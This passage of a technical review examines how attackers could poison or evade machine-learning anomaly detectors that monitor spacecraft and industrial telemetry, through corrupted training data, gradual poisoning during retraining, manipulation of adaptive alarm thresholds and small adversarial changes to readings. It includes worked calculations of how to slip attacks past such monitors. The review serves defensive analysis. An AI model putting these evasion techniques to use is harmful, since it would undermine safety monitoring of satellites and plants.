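Here $J$ is the model's error on a training example with input $x_t$ and correct output $y_t$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta J$ points in the direction in which the error grows fastest, so each step moves the parameters the opposite way. If $\eta$ is too large, the steps overshoot. For example, if the error depends on a single parameter as $J=\tfrac{1}{2}h\theta^2$, which is smallest at zero, each step multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\eta h$. If $\eta h$ is greater than 2, each step moves the parameter further from zero and increases the model's error.

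The model's mean squared error was close to zero at a learning rate of 0.001. The malware raised the rate to between 0.5 and 0.9, and in the four cases Thummala and colleagues report, the error rose to between $1.2\times10^{25}$ and $8.8\times10^{25}$. They describe this as a total compromise of navigation. But their unattacked model already had an error of about $3\times10^{22}$ at a learning rate of 0.05, so the results are mainly evidence that this model needs a very small learning rate. Errors of this size should be obvious in any test before upload.

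Similar damage to a detector could be harder to spot. An operator who sets the threshold from scores on normal data, as Capelli and colleagues did for their reaction wheels, will get roughly the intended false positive rate even if the model is useless, because the threshold rises along with the scores. So the operator would have to test the detector on known faults to find out that its recall had collapsed.

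An attacker who controls the upload has little need to poison the training data. Thummala and colleagues expect someone with command access to alter or delete the model directly instead of using subtler methods. They also mention stored thresholds as a possible target. Raising a detector's threshold could suppress its alarms without changing the model.

Training on board avoids the upload, but it exposes the training process to anyone who has compromised the spacecraft. If several satellites train a model together, one compromised satellite can also pass a harmful update to the others.

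### What an attacker would need to know

An attacker who can write to a training archive does not need full knowledge of the model to poison it. Adding many windows that contain the disturbance to be hidden may be enough, though knowing the model helps the attacker use fewer windows and choose ones that attract less attention. The literature often treats access to the training data and knowledge of the model together. Thummala and colleagues, for example, class poisoning as a "white-box" attack, in which the attacker knows the model's design, parameters and training data.

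Some of this knowledge is public. Research papers describe detectors in detail, including the length of the telemetry window, and ESA has released years of real telemetry from its missions. An attacker could train a substitute detector on such data, practise the attack on it, and hope it also works on the real one. Thummala and colleagues call this a transfer attack. They argue that spacecraft used to be partly protected because each mission ran its own specialised software, and that this protection is weakening as missions adopt shared software such as NASA's open-source flight system.

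An outsider would still find it hard to tell whether the poisoning had worked, because alarms normally appear on a screen in a control centre, where only staff can see them. If an alarm triggered an automatic response, outsiders would get some information, because they might be able to observe from the ground that a satellite had turned or stopped transmitting.

In *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems*, a paper presented in February 2026, Shigol, Peled and colleagues tried to quantify how easily an attacker could reach each part of a satellite system. They weighted users' equipment at 1.0, the ground segment at 0.7, the payload at 0.4 and the satellite bus (the systems that keep the satellite running) at 0.1, where 1 is the easiest to attack. They combined these weights with success rates from published attack experiments and applied the method to five uses of machine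 learning, including two anomaly detectors. Poisoning was among the leading risks for all five, even when they varied the weights.

The team acknowledges that the weights are its own estimates, and it carried out no attacks. The paper's summary also seems inconsistent with its scores. It calls telemetry-based fault detection "especially vulnerable", but satellite health monitoring, the use case that fits this description, has an average score of 7.23 for attacks on a model's integrity, the second lowest of the five use cases. Dynamic beamforming, which steers a communications satellite's beams, scores 9.03. The assessment gives operators a reason to examine their training pipelines, but they cannot use it to judge how likely an attack is.

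### How threat catalogues describe poisoning

Security teams often use public catalogues of attack techniques to plan their defences. The Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit, maintains the main one for spacecraft, SPARTA (Space Attack Research and Tactic Analysis). New Space Economy, a website about the space industry, reports that version 3.2 came out on 11 March 2026. SPARTA has two entries on poisoning training data, which differ in the attacker's goal.

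Entry DE-0003.12 is about getting past security monitoring. MITRE's *Poison AI/ML Training for Evasion*, which reproduces the entry in a knowledge base of defensive techniques, gives as examples detectors that examine telemetry, command content, or the features of a radio signal that identify its transmitter. Poisoning can lead such a detector to treat an attacker's behaviour as normal or to flag harmless patterns, so the entry covers false alarms as well as missed attacks. The attacker might switch labels, leave out rare but important training examples, or create a "clean-label" backdoor, in which the altered examples look harmless but contain a trigger.

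*Modify On-Board Values* (EX-0012.13), a 2022 entry by The Aerospace Corporation, describes poisoning as a way to make a space system misbehave when an attacker chooses. In the entry's current text, poisoned data may enter through science archives, simulated scenes, test data or routine telemetry. The operator then trains a model on these data and sends it to the spacecraft as an ordinary update. Later, a trigger in an image, a radio signal or the telemetry can suppress a detection or cause a false positive. The entry mainly recommends protecting the training data and checking them before use.

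In the 2022 wording of both entries, the Aerospace Corporation said it would not be hard to slip poisoned examples unnoticed into datasets of thousands or millions of points. The revision dropped this claim, which is questionable because a few examples might go unnoticed but may not be enough to change what the model learns.

Thummala and colleagues criticised SPARTA in 2024 for treating poisoning only as a way to evade detection and for not separating training on the ground from training in orbit. On the first point, they overlooked EX-0012.13, which dates from 2022 and already described backdoors in models of any kind. Their second point is still partly valid, because the current EX-0012.13 covers a model's path from the ground to the spacecraft but does not specifically cover models that learn on board.

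Other catalogues covered less. Weber and Franke found in 2024 that neither ATT&CK, the most widely used general catalogue of attack techniques, nor SPACE-SHIELD, ESA's version for space systems, contained any techniques specific to AI. SPARTA covered poisoned training data and false sensor data but few other AI-specific techniques. A team that relied on ATT&CK or SPACE-SHIELD alone could therefore have completed a threat analysis without considering who can write to the training archive. In February 2026, Shigol and colleagues were still calling for a unified framework for attacks on machine learning in space.

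ESA has since funded its own catalogue through a project called PINEBERRY. The public summary, ESA's *Graphical Introduction to AI Security Risks for Space Applications* (2025), covers nine common risks, with possible countermeasures and links to existing security standards. KP Labs' *PINEBERRY* (2025), an announcement by the Polish company that led the technical work, lists data poisoning among the vulnerabilities the project addresses and describes planned competitions to attack and defend AI models, including ones for satellite telemetry. The full catalogue is open only to registered users from ESA member states.

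### What the public record contains

In 2022, intruders did great damage through the ground segment of Viasat's KA-SAT network, disabling modems across Europe. An attacker who wanted to change a training archive or distribute an altered model would want similar access to a central system that controls many devices. But the KA-SAT attackers used their access to cut off customers, and nothing in Stein and colleagues' account involves a learned detector. The systems that manage customers' modems may also be separate from those that store a satellite's telemetry.

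Overall incident counts are even less informative about poisoning. The total in Peled and colleagues' list of satellite incidents shows that attackers are interested in space systems, but not how many of them reached a detector's training data.

Neither SPARTA's two entries nor the assessment by Shigol and colleagues cites a case in which someone poisoned a detector on an operating space system. Falsifying telemetry from an on-board component would be one way to do it, but Vanlyssel and colleagues say there is no publicly confirmed case of this in orbit. The closest precedent they give is an attack on the ground, in which the Stuxnet malware damaged hundreds of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant while operators saw normal readings. The false readings deceived the operators, but no model learned from them.

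One likely reason for the lack of cases is that there have been few detectors to poison. Most are still in development or testing. Shigol and colleagues describe machine learning for telemetry as an aid to operators and say that researchers have tested most space applications only in simulations or testbeds.

Even if an attack had happened, the operator might not know. A detector poisoned to hide an intrusion would raise no alarm, which is also what the operator would see if nothing were wrong. A detector poisoned to raise false alarms would be almost as hard to recognise. Where most alarms are already false, as on the full set of channels in ESA's benchmark, a few more would hardly stand out. An operator might well blame drift and retrain the model, perhaps on the same poisoned data.

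An investigation could also fail for lack of evidence. In the *Silent Subversion* experiment, the ground logs could not show which component had produced a reading. To prove that someone had poisoned a model, an investigator would probably need an untouched copy of the training data to compare with the version the model learned from. An operator who had overwritten the old data during routine retraining would not have one.

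Operators who find something may prefer to keep it quiet. Vanlyssel and colleagues point out that a supplier whose component turned out to be malicious would face claims for damages and a loss of reputation. A commercial operator might worry about losing customers, and a military one would probably classify the incident. In a report on a seminar about the security of space systems, Abbasi, Falco and colleagues call for "safe-harbor" policies for disclosing vulnerabilities, and for giving researchers access to realistic systems and data. Safe-harbor policies usually protect people who report security flaws in good faith from legal action. They would make it easier for outsiders to reveal a weakness in a detector, but would not oblige an operator to reveal that someone had already exploited it.

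## Can a detector that keeps retraining be led to accept an attack?

Normal behaviour drifts, so operators retrain their detectors, usually on recent data that raised no alarm. In gradual poisoning, the attacker first supplies data that are slightly unusual but stay below the alarm threshold. These data enter the next training set as normal examples, so the retrained detector accepts slightly stranger data, which the attacker supplies next. After enough rounds, the detector accepts the attack itself. The attacker needs only some influence over what the detector observes, not write access to the training archive.

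### A toy detector

Suppose a detector's whole picture of normal is a single point, the centre $c$. It accepts a new point $x$ if it lies within distance 1 of the centre and raises an alarm otherwise. It learns only from points it accepts, by moving the centre a little towards each one:

$$c' = c+\frac{x-c}{n}$$

The larger $n$ is, the less a new point moves the centre. The attacker wants the detector to accept a target at distance 3 from the original centre, so the centre has to move by 2. The most useful point to add at any moment lies at the edge of what the detector accepts, in the direction of the target. It is 1 away from the centre, so it moves the centre by $1/n$.

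If $n$ stays at 100, the attacker needs 200 points. A fixed $n$ means that the detector gradually forgets its old data. If it keeps everything, $n$ grows with each point and the steps shrink. After $i$ points the centre has moved by

$$\sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{1}{100+k}\approx\ln\left(1+\frac{i}{100}\right)$$

Moving the centre by 2 now takes about 640 points. The gap between the two detectors widens quickly for more distant targets. Moving the centre by 5 takes 500 points against the forgetful detector and nearly 15,000 against the one with a long memory. However, the detector with a long memory also adapts more and more slowly to harmless drift.

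So far the attacker has supplied every new point. Now suppose only 10% of the new points are poisoned and the rest sit exactly at the original centre. Each poisoned point pushes the centre away by $1/n$, and each normal point pulls it back by $c/n$. These balance when $0.1 = 0.9c$, so the centre settles near 0.11, and the attacker cannot reach the target at distance 3 however long the attack continues.

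For a poisoned share $\nu$, the balance point is $\nu/(1-\nu)$, which reaches 1 when half the points are poisoned. Above one half, the centre eventually moves more than 1 away from the normal data, and the detector starts rejecting normal points and stops learning from them. Nothing then pulls the centre back, so the attacker can move it anywhere. An operator would almost certainly notice, because every normal point raises a false alarm, but an attacker who only wanted false alarms could stop there.

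### The formal results

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) analyse this type of detector for data with any number of dimensions. Their attacker can add data but not alter existing data, and always knows where the centre is. They measure the centre's movement $D$ in multiples of the acceptance radius. For a fixed $n$, they prove that the best attack achieves $D=i/n$. For a growing $n$, the limit is $\ln(1+i/n)$, in line with Nelson and Joseph's optimistic 2006 result. The balance point $\nu/(1-\nu)$ also comes from Kloft and Laskov's paper.

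A real detector with a limited memory has to choose which old point to drop. Dropping one at random gives the attacker the same progress on average. Dropping the point nearest to the new one preserves variety, but in simulations the attack still advanced at a steady rate, and faster when the data had more dimensions. Kloft and Laskov treat dropping the oldest point as essentially equivalent to the fixed-$n$ rule. In the toy example it is worse for the defender, because each poisoned point replaces one at the original centre, so the attacker needs only about 117 points instead of 200.

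Real normal data are spread out, so a moving centre starts to reject some of them well before it has moved by 1. Kloft and Laskov turn this into a defence. If the false positive rate exceeds a limit $\alpha$, the operator switches off learning and restores a safe earlier model. The expected movement then stays below

$$\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

With 10% poisoned data and a limit of 0.5%, this comes to 0.117, barely more than the 0.111 in the toy case.

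They tested the theory on web requests recorded at a German research institute and on 20 types of software exploit. An attacker with full control of the new data had to replace at most 35% of 250 training requests. With partial control, the attacker needed to control between 5.5% and 15% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. For one exploit, the formula gave a minimum of 15.2%, and in a simulation the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

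These shares are small because the exploits lay outside the accepted region by only 6% to 18% of its radius. Controlling 10% of the data does not work against the toy target, but it would have been enough for five of the 20 exploits. An intruder whose attack deviates only slightly from normal therefore needs far less poisoned data than one whose attack deviates a lot.

### Two studies of a water plant

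The proofs cover a detector with one centre and a fixed radius. Autoencoders don't have such simple geometry, so researchers have had to study them through experiments. The early experiments used industrial plants.

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) used recordings from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. The recordings contain 51 sensor and actuator values per second and cover seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. In a typical attack, a false water level leads the plant's controller to overflow a tank or pump it dry.

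In the study, the attacker controls a sensor and knows everything about the detector, including when it retrains. The attacker's false readings reach both the controller and the detector. Only data that raise no alarm enter the next training set. The team tried two ways of choosing the poisoned data.

Interpolation starts with a normal recording and the planned attack, and tests a recording halfway between them. If the detector raises an alarm, the program takes a smaller step. If not, it adds the recording to the training data, retrains the detector and takes the next step from there. It stops when the attack no longer raises an alarm or the steps become too small to matter.

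The back-gradient method calculates which change to the poison would help most. Let $w$ be the detector's trained parameters, $y_c$ the poisoned recording and $L$ the detector's error on the planned attack. The attacker wants to reduce $L$, and the poison affects it only through the parameters:

$$\nabla_{y_c}L=\left(\frac{\partial w}{\partial y_c}\right)^{\top}\nabla_w L$$

The second factor is easy to compute, but the first is hard because $w$ results from many small training steps. The program therefore runs the training backwards, undoing one step at a time and adding up the poison's influence on each. It then adjusts the poison slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Both methods also check that normal data still pass, since a burst of false alarms could expose the attacker.

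In the 2020 study, Kravchik and Shabtai tried ten attacks on the detector. Most set a sensor far outside the range seen in training, so the researchers clipped those to milder values. They still reported success for only four, and one of the four needed no poison because its residual was below the threshold from the start. Halving the threshold stopped that attack, and adding two related signals to the model stopped the other three. The researchers concluded that such detectors are strongly resilient.

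A year later, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, reported nearly the opposite. They tested seven of the same attacks, all on tank levels, against detectors that read windows of 2, 10, 20 or 30 time steps. Interpolation succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations and the back-gradient method in 20. The successful runs needed between one and 39 poisoned recordings. Interpolation's three failures all involved the same attack, which was tested with a threshold of 0.1 instead of the usual 0.2.

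### Why the results differ

The 2021 paper does not cite the 2020 one, so the explanation for their different results has to come from comparing the two set-ups. The 2020 detector used two-step windows, which the later study found easiest to poison, so window length does not explain the difference. The number of signals alone does not explain it either, because a 2020 model of the first tank's level, inflow, valve and pump resisted two of the attacks, while a 2021 model of the same four signals accepted both.

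Scaling may account for part of the difference. The team scaled normal plant readings to between 0 and 1 in 2020, and to between −0.5 and 0.5 in 2021. The last layer of the 2021 autoencoder can only produce values between −1 and 1. The 2020 paper does not mention this limit but takes its network from the same earlier publication as the 2021 paper. If the limit applied there too, poisoning could not have taught the model to reproduce a reading above 1, and an attack clipped to 1.25 would always have left a residual of at least 0.25, above the threshold of 0.2.

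The results only partly fit this explanation. In 2020, four of the five attacks described as raising a reading failed, and three of the four reported successes lowered a reading, where the network still had the range from 0 to −1 available. The fourth success is described as raising the first tank's level, which counts against the explanation unless the description is wrong. The description may be wrong, because the 2021 paper describes the attack in the same words but gives its size as negative. Two attacks that lowered a flow reading also failed, so scaling can't explain all the failures.

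The two studies also used different attack data. The 2020 study used the recorded attacks, which contain the false readings but not the true ones they replaced, so the team had to start from each attack and work back to a version that raised no alarm. In 2021 the team applied the same manipulations to normal recordings, so it knew the true readings and could start from them.

This made the experiment cleaner but probably also made the attack easier. In a running plant, the controller responds to a false water level by switching pumps and valves, and a detector that monitors them can detect the change. Editing one sensor's readings in an old recording doesn't cause any switching. This may be why the extra signals helped in 2020 and not in 2021.

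The two studies suggest that gradual poisoning can work against an autoencoder, but they give little evidence of how often it would work in a real plant. Both assumed an attacker with complete knowledge of the detector, and neither ran on live equipment. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, later added a simulated chemical plant whose controllers do react. They report that this showed how hard it is to poison a system under active control.

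### Defences from the 2021 study

The simplest defence was to lower the threshold. Each round of poisoning can then move the detector less, and the attack itself has to produce a smaller residual to pass. Kravchik and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms on the plant's data. Spacecraft operators may not be able to do the same. On the full telemetry of two ESA missions, the detectors in ESA's benchmark already raised so many false alarms that a lower threshold would make them even less usable.

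Longer windows also helped, because the attacker has to keep more consecutive readings consistent with each other. The detector's F1 over all the attacks in the dataset fell only slightly, from 0.846 with single readings to between 0.824 and 0.831 with windows of 10 to 40 steps.

The team also ran two detectors side by side, one with windows of two steps and one with windows of 22, and raised an alarm if either detected an anomaly. On artificial sine waves, an attack of a given size needed eight poisoned samples against the first detector alone, five against the second alone, and 62 against the pair. The attack still succeeded, but 62 samples is about six times the original training data, which gives an operator more time to notice.

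The 2021 team deliberately built in another protection, a limit on the network's output. Retraining cannot move this limit, so it works somewhat like a traditional alarm limit. An operator could get a similar benefit by keeping the old fixed limits alongside the learned detector. Neither measure would stop an attack whose readings stay within the normal range.

### Contaminated training data in 2026

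Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested a cruder attack in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*. They mixed samples of real attacks into SWaT's normal training data, in amounts from 1% to 10% of the clean set. Unlike in gradual poisoning, the samples do not have to get past a detector first, so the attacker needs access to the archive or a labelling mistake to exploit. But the study does compare 11 detectors under the same contamination. The table shows six of them, with the F1 score after clean training and the largest loss in any test.

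| Detector | F1, clean training | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on sequences | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Autoencoder on single readings | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.000 |

The detectors that did best on clean data tended to degrade most when poisoned. Adding 1% of randomly chosen attack samples cut the nearest-neighbour detector's score from 0.848 to about 0.335. This detector scores a reading by its distance to the fifth-nearest training example, so a few attack samples can make similar attacks look normal. ESA's log-monitoring platform uses only the nearest message, so one bad entry could be enough to make an attack look normal. Principal component analysis, which describes the data by a few main directions of variation, depends much less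 on individual samples.

The isolation forest's performance did not drop, but it missed 42% of attack readings even after clean training, so its stability alone is of little use.

The large losses may also be somewhat exaggerated. For every detector in the table except the sequence autoencoder, Ozbek and colleagues split individual readings at random between training and testing. An injected sample could therefore come from the same attack as a test sample, just one second earlier. This is a fair test of an attacker who poisons the detector with the exact attack planned for later, but it is weaker evidence about contamination with other attacks. Adding random noise to normal samples had little effect, but the team tried only one, fairly small, noise level.

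Gradual poisoning depends on staying below the threshold in every round, and related work on controllers suggests another way to do that. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) describes an attack that changes the data engineers use to design a controller but leaves each sample's anomaly score, its Mahalanobis distance, unchanged. For example, a motor current and a temperature that are both 2 units above their averages get the same score as when both are 2 units below, so an attacker can reverse every deviation in a recording without changing any score. The published attack uses more general transformations that vary over time. It targets controllers, but a detector's operator who screens training data by this score alone would also miss such changes.

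### What carries over to spacecraft

All of these experiments used data from industrial plants, web traffic or artificial signals, so applying their results to spacecraft is an inference. Spacecraft differ from those settings in some ways that help the attacker and in others that help the defender.

An attacker can control a larger share of the new data through a compromised sensor than through web traffic. In web traffic, honest requests keep arriving and pull the centre back. A compromised sensor sends no honest readings, so the attacker's share of that channel's new data is 100%, and only the older data and the other channels keep the model from shifting. An attacker who falsifies telemetry on the radio link is in a weaker position, because if they could reach one ground-station pass in ten, their share would be roughly 10% and the toy model's limit would apply.

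Poisoning can also have side effects, depending on where the attacker falsifies the data. In the water plant, the controller acts on every poisoned reading. A satellite's attitude control would also act on false star tracker readings, so a slow shift in them would turn the satellite slightly off target. Payload engineers might notice the shifted images before the telemetry detector raised an alarm. Altering telemetry on its way to the ground, or in the archive, has no such effect.

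Orbital cycles can help both the defender and the attacker. In low Earth orbit, temperatures and solar-array currents repeat roughly every 90 minutes, and engineers can calculate when the satellite should enter the Earth's shadow. Poisoned telemetry cannot shift this calculation, so a detector can use it as a reference. But the same cycle gives an attacker about 15 chances a day to repeat a small change at the same point in the orbit, and seasonal changes in eclipse length could hide a slow trend from a detector that doesn't account for them.

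Spacecraft channels are closely linked, which should make it harder to falsify just one. A false battery voltage, for example, has to agree with the battery's current and temperature and with the output of the solar panels. In the 2020 study, two extra signals were enough to block several attacks, which partly supports this. But malicious software on board might be able to falsify several channels together. Monitoring more channels also tends to produce more false alarms, so the operator may raise the alarm threshold, which could let larger falsifications go undetected.

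An attacker on the spacecraft can keep falsifying the stored readings between contacts, so short contacts limit the attack less than one might expect. But the delay between contacts gives the operator a chance to check data in bulk before training on them. Kloft and Laskov similarly recommend holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, until there are enough to estimate the false positive rate reliably.

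The toy model suggests that retraining less often gives only modest protection. Suppose a detector always trains on the latest year of data, and from some day on the attacker controls every new reading of the relevant channel. If the operator retrains daily, the detector accepts the target at distance 3 after about 14 months. If the operator retrains every three months, this takes six rounds, or 18 months. Infrequent retraining also gives the attacker time to prepare. In the 2021 study, one round of calculation on artificial signals took up to 84 seconds, which is too slow for poisoning in real time but fast enough when the next training run is weeks away.

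The amount of old data makes a much bigger difference. If an operator has seven years of clean telemetry, as for one mission in ESA's benchmark, and never discards any, moving the centre by 2 would take about 45 years. Moving it by only 0.1, which would have been enough for several of the web exploits, would take about nine months with the seven-year archive and five weeks with the one-year window.

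A long archive gives less protection for rare events. Seven years of telemetry contain only 14 examples of a manoeuvre performed twice a year, so two poisoned examples would be enough to cause a shift of 0.1 in a model that judged these manoeuvres separately.

Drift limits how much an operator can rely on old data. Kravchik and colleagues cite a study of two recordings made at different times at the same water plant. The plant had changed so much between them that a detector trained on the older recording was useless on the newer one. The ESA mission with the seven-year training set also has severe drift in its last 18 months. An operator who responds by training only on recent telemetry will get fewer false alarms but make the detector much easier to poison.

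## Can the alarm threshold be exploited when the training data are clean?

Some detectors adapt without retraining by recalculating their alarm threshold from recent residuals. An attacker who can make those residuals larger or smaller for a while can move the threshold without touching the training data. A fixed threshold prevents this, but an attacker who knows its value can try to keep the residuals just below it.

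### Fixed and adaptive thresholds

A designer can set a fixed threshold once, but the noise may later change. *Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Actuator Systems* (2022), a study of equipment on the ground, gives the example of radio interference that is strong by day and weak at night. A threshold high enough to avoid false alarms by day makes the detector less sensitive than it could be at night. An adaptive threshold rises and falls with the noise.

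Setting limits by hand takes a lot of expert time because spacecraft can have thousands of channels, and what is normal in each depends on recent commands and the surroundings. Nguyen and colleagues report that many monitoring systems still use predefined limits.

Research on control systems on the ground describes two ways to exploit a fixed threshold. Suppose a detector monitors one residual with a variance of 1 and raises an alarm when its square exceeds 9. In a "zero-alarm" attack, the attacker holds the residual just under 3 for as long as necessary. But if residuals follow a normal distribution when there is no attack, about 27 in 10,000 trigger an alarm by chance, so a long period without alarms could look suspicious. In a "hidden" attack, the attacker lets the alarm go off at its usual rate. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) assumes this kind of attacker, who must know the threshold,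 the usual alarm rate and the covariance of the residuals.

Counting alarms won't expose a hidden attack, but a residual that stays close to 3 no longer varies randomly. *Detection of Hidden Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems from Serial Magnitude and Sign Randomness Inconsistencies* (2021) describes a detector that tests for this loss of randomness.

### NASA's adaptive threshold

*Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues, 2018) describes Telemanom, a detector built at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and later tested in ESA's benchmark. Each channel has its own neural network, which predicts the next value from the previous 250 values and from encoded information about recent commands. The error is the absolute difference between the actual and predicted values, $e=|y-\hat y|$. Sudden but normal changes are hard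 to predict and cause spikes in the error, so the detector smooths the errors with a weighted average that favours recent ones.

It then sets a threshold from the latest 2,100 smoothed errors, $\mathbf e_s$. There is one per minute, so they cover 35 hours:

$$\epsilon=\mu(\mathbf e_s)+z\,\sigma(\mathbf e_s)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. In the experiments, the detector tried every multiple $z$ from 2.5 to 10 in steps of 0.5. For each one, it removed all errors above the resulting threshold and worked out the fraction by which the mean fell, $d_\mu$, and the fraction by which the standard deviation fell, $d_\sigma$. It then chose the multiple that maximised

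$$\frac{d_\mu+d_\sigma}{n+r^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of errors above the threshold and $r$ is the number of separate runs they form. The rule therefore prefers a threshold that isolates a few extreme errors responsible for much of the variation.

Next, the detector prunes weak alarms. It lists the highest error of each run in descending order, followed by the highest error below the threshold, and looks for drops of more than 13% between consecutive values. Runs above such a drop remain alarms, and the detector reclassifies the rest as normal. For channels that still raise too many alarms, operators can also set a minimum score, where the score is the run's highest error minus the threshold, divided by $\mu+\sigma$.

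On 105 anomalies in real telemetry from the SMAP satellite and the MSL rover, pruning raised precision from 48.9% to 87.5% and lowered recall from 84.8% to 80.0%. The team called the precision overly optimistic because each recording covered only about five days around a known anomaly. The datasets also have known flaws.

SMAP's engineers began piloting the detector in October 2017. They ran it on over 700 channels and retrained its models every three days. It found several confirmed anomalies, but false positives were a major obstacle to making it central to their work.

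### How an attacker could move the threshold

The weakness is easier to see with a simpler rule that always sets the threshold at the mean of recent errors plus three standard deviations. If the mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.2, the threshold is 1.6 and an error of 2.0 triggers an alarm. A noisier stretch, with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, raises the threshold to 2.4, so an error of 2.0 no longer triggers an alarm. A very quiet stretch, with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05, lowers it to 0.95, so an ordinary error of 1.1 triggers one.

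An attacker can raise the threshold without setting off an alarm. If the attacker holds the error at 1.55, just below the original threshold, the threshold passes 2.0 once these errors make up about 24% of the history. With a 35-hour history, this takes about eight hours. The attacker may not need to falsify anything, and can instead wait for a manoeuvre or a real fault to produce a noisy stretch.

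The full NASA rule has the same weakness because it always sets the threshold at least 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. In the noisy stretch, the lowest possible threshold is 2.2, so an error of 2.0 does not raise an alarm.

The published formulas also keep flagged errors in the history, so a large decoy can hide a smaller attack. Suppose the smoothed error usually has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and a decoy raises it to 10 for 20 minutes. The decoy triggers an alarm, but it also raises the lowest possible threshold from 1.5 to 3.3 until it leaves the history about a day and a half later. Engineers would be investigating the channel during this time, which might or might not help them notice a second problem.

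Pruning gives some protection against false alarms after a quiet stretch. The detector would discard an alarm with an error of 1.1 unless the next-highest error was below about 0.96. But pruning can also help hide an attack. Suppose an intrusion causes an error peak of 2.0 and the highest error below the threshold is 1.4. The detector keeps the alarm because the drop is 30%. If the attacker also causes separate peaks of 1.8 and 1.6, the successive drops are 10%, 11% and 12.5%, and the detector discards all three alarms.

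These examples are calculations from the published formulas. Nobody appears to have published a test of the NASA rule against an attacker. *Should I Raise The Red Flag* (2019), a survey of anomaly scoring methods, argues without an experiment that gradual anomalies can raise the NASA threshold until it misses real attacks. It also argues that filters like the minimum score are easy to exploit. For example, an attacker could cause harmless alarms until the operator raises the minimum, then carry out an attack with a similar score.

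### Small changes to the telemetry

An attacker can also leave the threshold alone and alter the readings. Tariq, Le and Woo (2022), in *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models’ Adversarial Vulnerability*, did this to three detectors using two standard methods from image recognition. The simpler method changes a window of readings $s$ to

$$s'=s+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_s L(s,y)\right)$$

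where $L$ is the model's error and $y$ is the correct output. Each reading moves by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction increases the error. The stronger method, projected gradient descent, took 40 such steps while keeping the total change small. The team standardised the data and set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1, so each reading could change by a tenth of a standard deviation.

Such small changes can add up. Suppose a model predicts the next reading as a weighted sum of 500 inputs, with weights that average 0.02 in size. If every input shifts by 0.1 in the most harmful direction, the prediction moves by 0.1 × 500 × 0.02 = 1, or one standard deviation.

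In one set of tests, the attacker knew everything about the detector. In the other, the attacker computed the changes on a simpler substitute model and applied them to the real detector. The table shows F1 scores for two of the detectors under the stronger method.

| Detector and data | No attack | Full knowledge | Substitute model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTAD-GAT, MSL (real rover telemetry) | 0.950 | 0.687 | 0.727 |
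| MTAD-GAT, SMAP (real satellite telemetry) | 0.894 | 0.775 | 0.815 |
| MTAD-GAT, computer servers | 0.999 | 0.665 | 0.749 |
| MSCRED, synthetic data | 0.890 | 0.492 | 0.655 |

The third detector, CLMPPCA, was in use at the Korea Aerospace Research Institute. On real telemetry from ten subsystems of the institute's KOMPSAT-5 satellite, the attack made prediction errors 5 to 42 times larger with full knowledge of the detector, and 2 to 26 times larger with a substitute model. After Tariq and colleagues reported the problem, CLMPPCA's developers reproduced the attacks on the deployed system. The system was offline when the paper appeared, while they looked for a defence. This test was much closer to operations than most evidence on attacks against spacecraft detectors, although it was not a real intrusion.

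CLMPPCA's threshold depends on a moving average, so a long attack might raise the threshold along with the errors and eventually stop the alarm. Tariq and colleagues report that the errors always stayed above the threshold, but they don't say whether the threshold adapted during the attack.

The study gives better evidence for false alarms than for missed attacks, because both methods increase the model's error, which these detectors treat as a sign of an anomaly. But the number of false alarms is unclear. According to the text, MSCRED flagged everything as an anomaly. If it had, its recall would be 100% and its precision about 1%, because about 1% of the data are anomalies. The reported recall is 50% and the reported precision is 48.5%. According to the abstract, performance fell as low as 0%, but the lowest F1 score in the detectors' results is 0.49.

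The paper reports no counts of missed attacks. An appendix states that MTAD-GAT flagged fewer anomalies on the MSL data under attack, but the main text attributes the drop in F1 on that data to false alarms.

Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026) tested a newer attack in *Fortifying Time Series* that can also stretch or shift a signal slightly in time. It cut the COUTA detector's F1 score from 0.896 to 0.694 on the MSL data and from 0.516 to 0.240 on ground-based water data. The attacker again knew the whole model, and the threshold was fixed. The team used point adjustment, so the scores before and after the attack are probably both too high.

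### What the attacker would have to do in practice

The attacker in Tariq and colleagues' study has compromised a sensor or the data link. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025), which draws on discussions with ESA's operations engineers, adds that an attacker could also tamper with data stored on servers. Anyone with such access could cause a false alarm with a single absurd reading, but an engineer would see it on a plot. If a change of a tenth of a standard deviation triggered the alarm, staff would probably not notice the change, so the detector would seem to be malfunctioning and they might switch it off.

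Small changes are less useful for hiding a large anomaly. If a reading is three standard deviations from the prediction, moving it 0.1 standard deviations closer still leaves a residual of 2.9, unless the attacker can also shift the prediction. An attacker who controls the telemetry might do better to replay an old recording of normal readings.

The attack formula also requires the correct output $y$. If the detector predicts the next reading, $y is that reading, and an attacker altering live data does not know it yet. Getting $y$ is easier with stored telemetry, because the attacker can see the whole recording before changing it.

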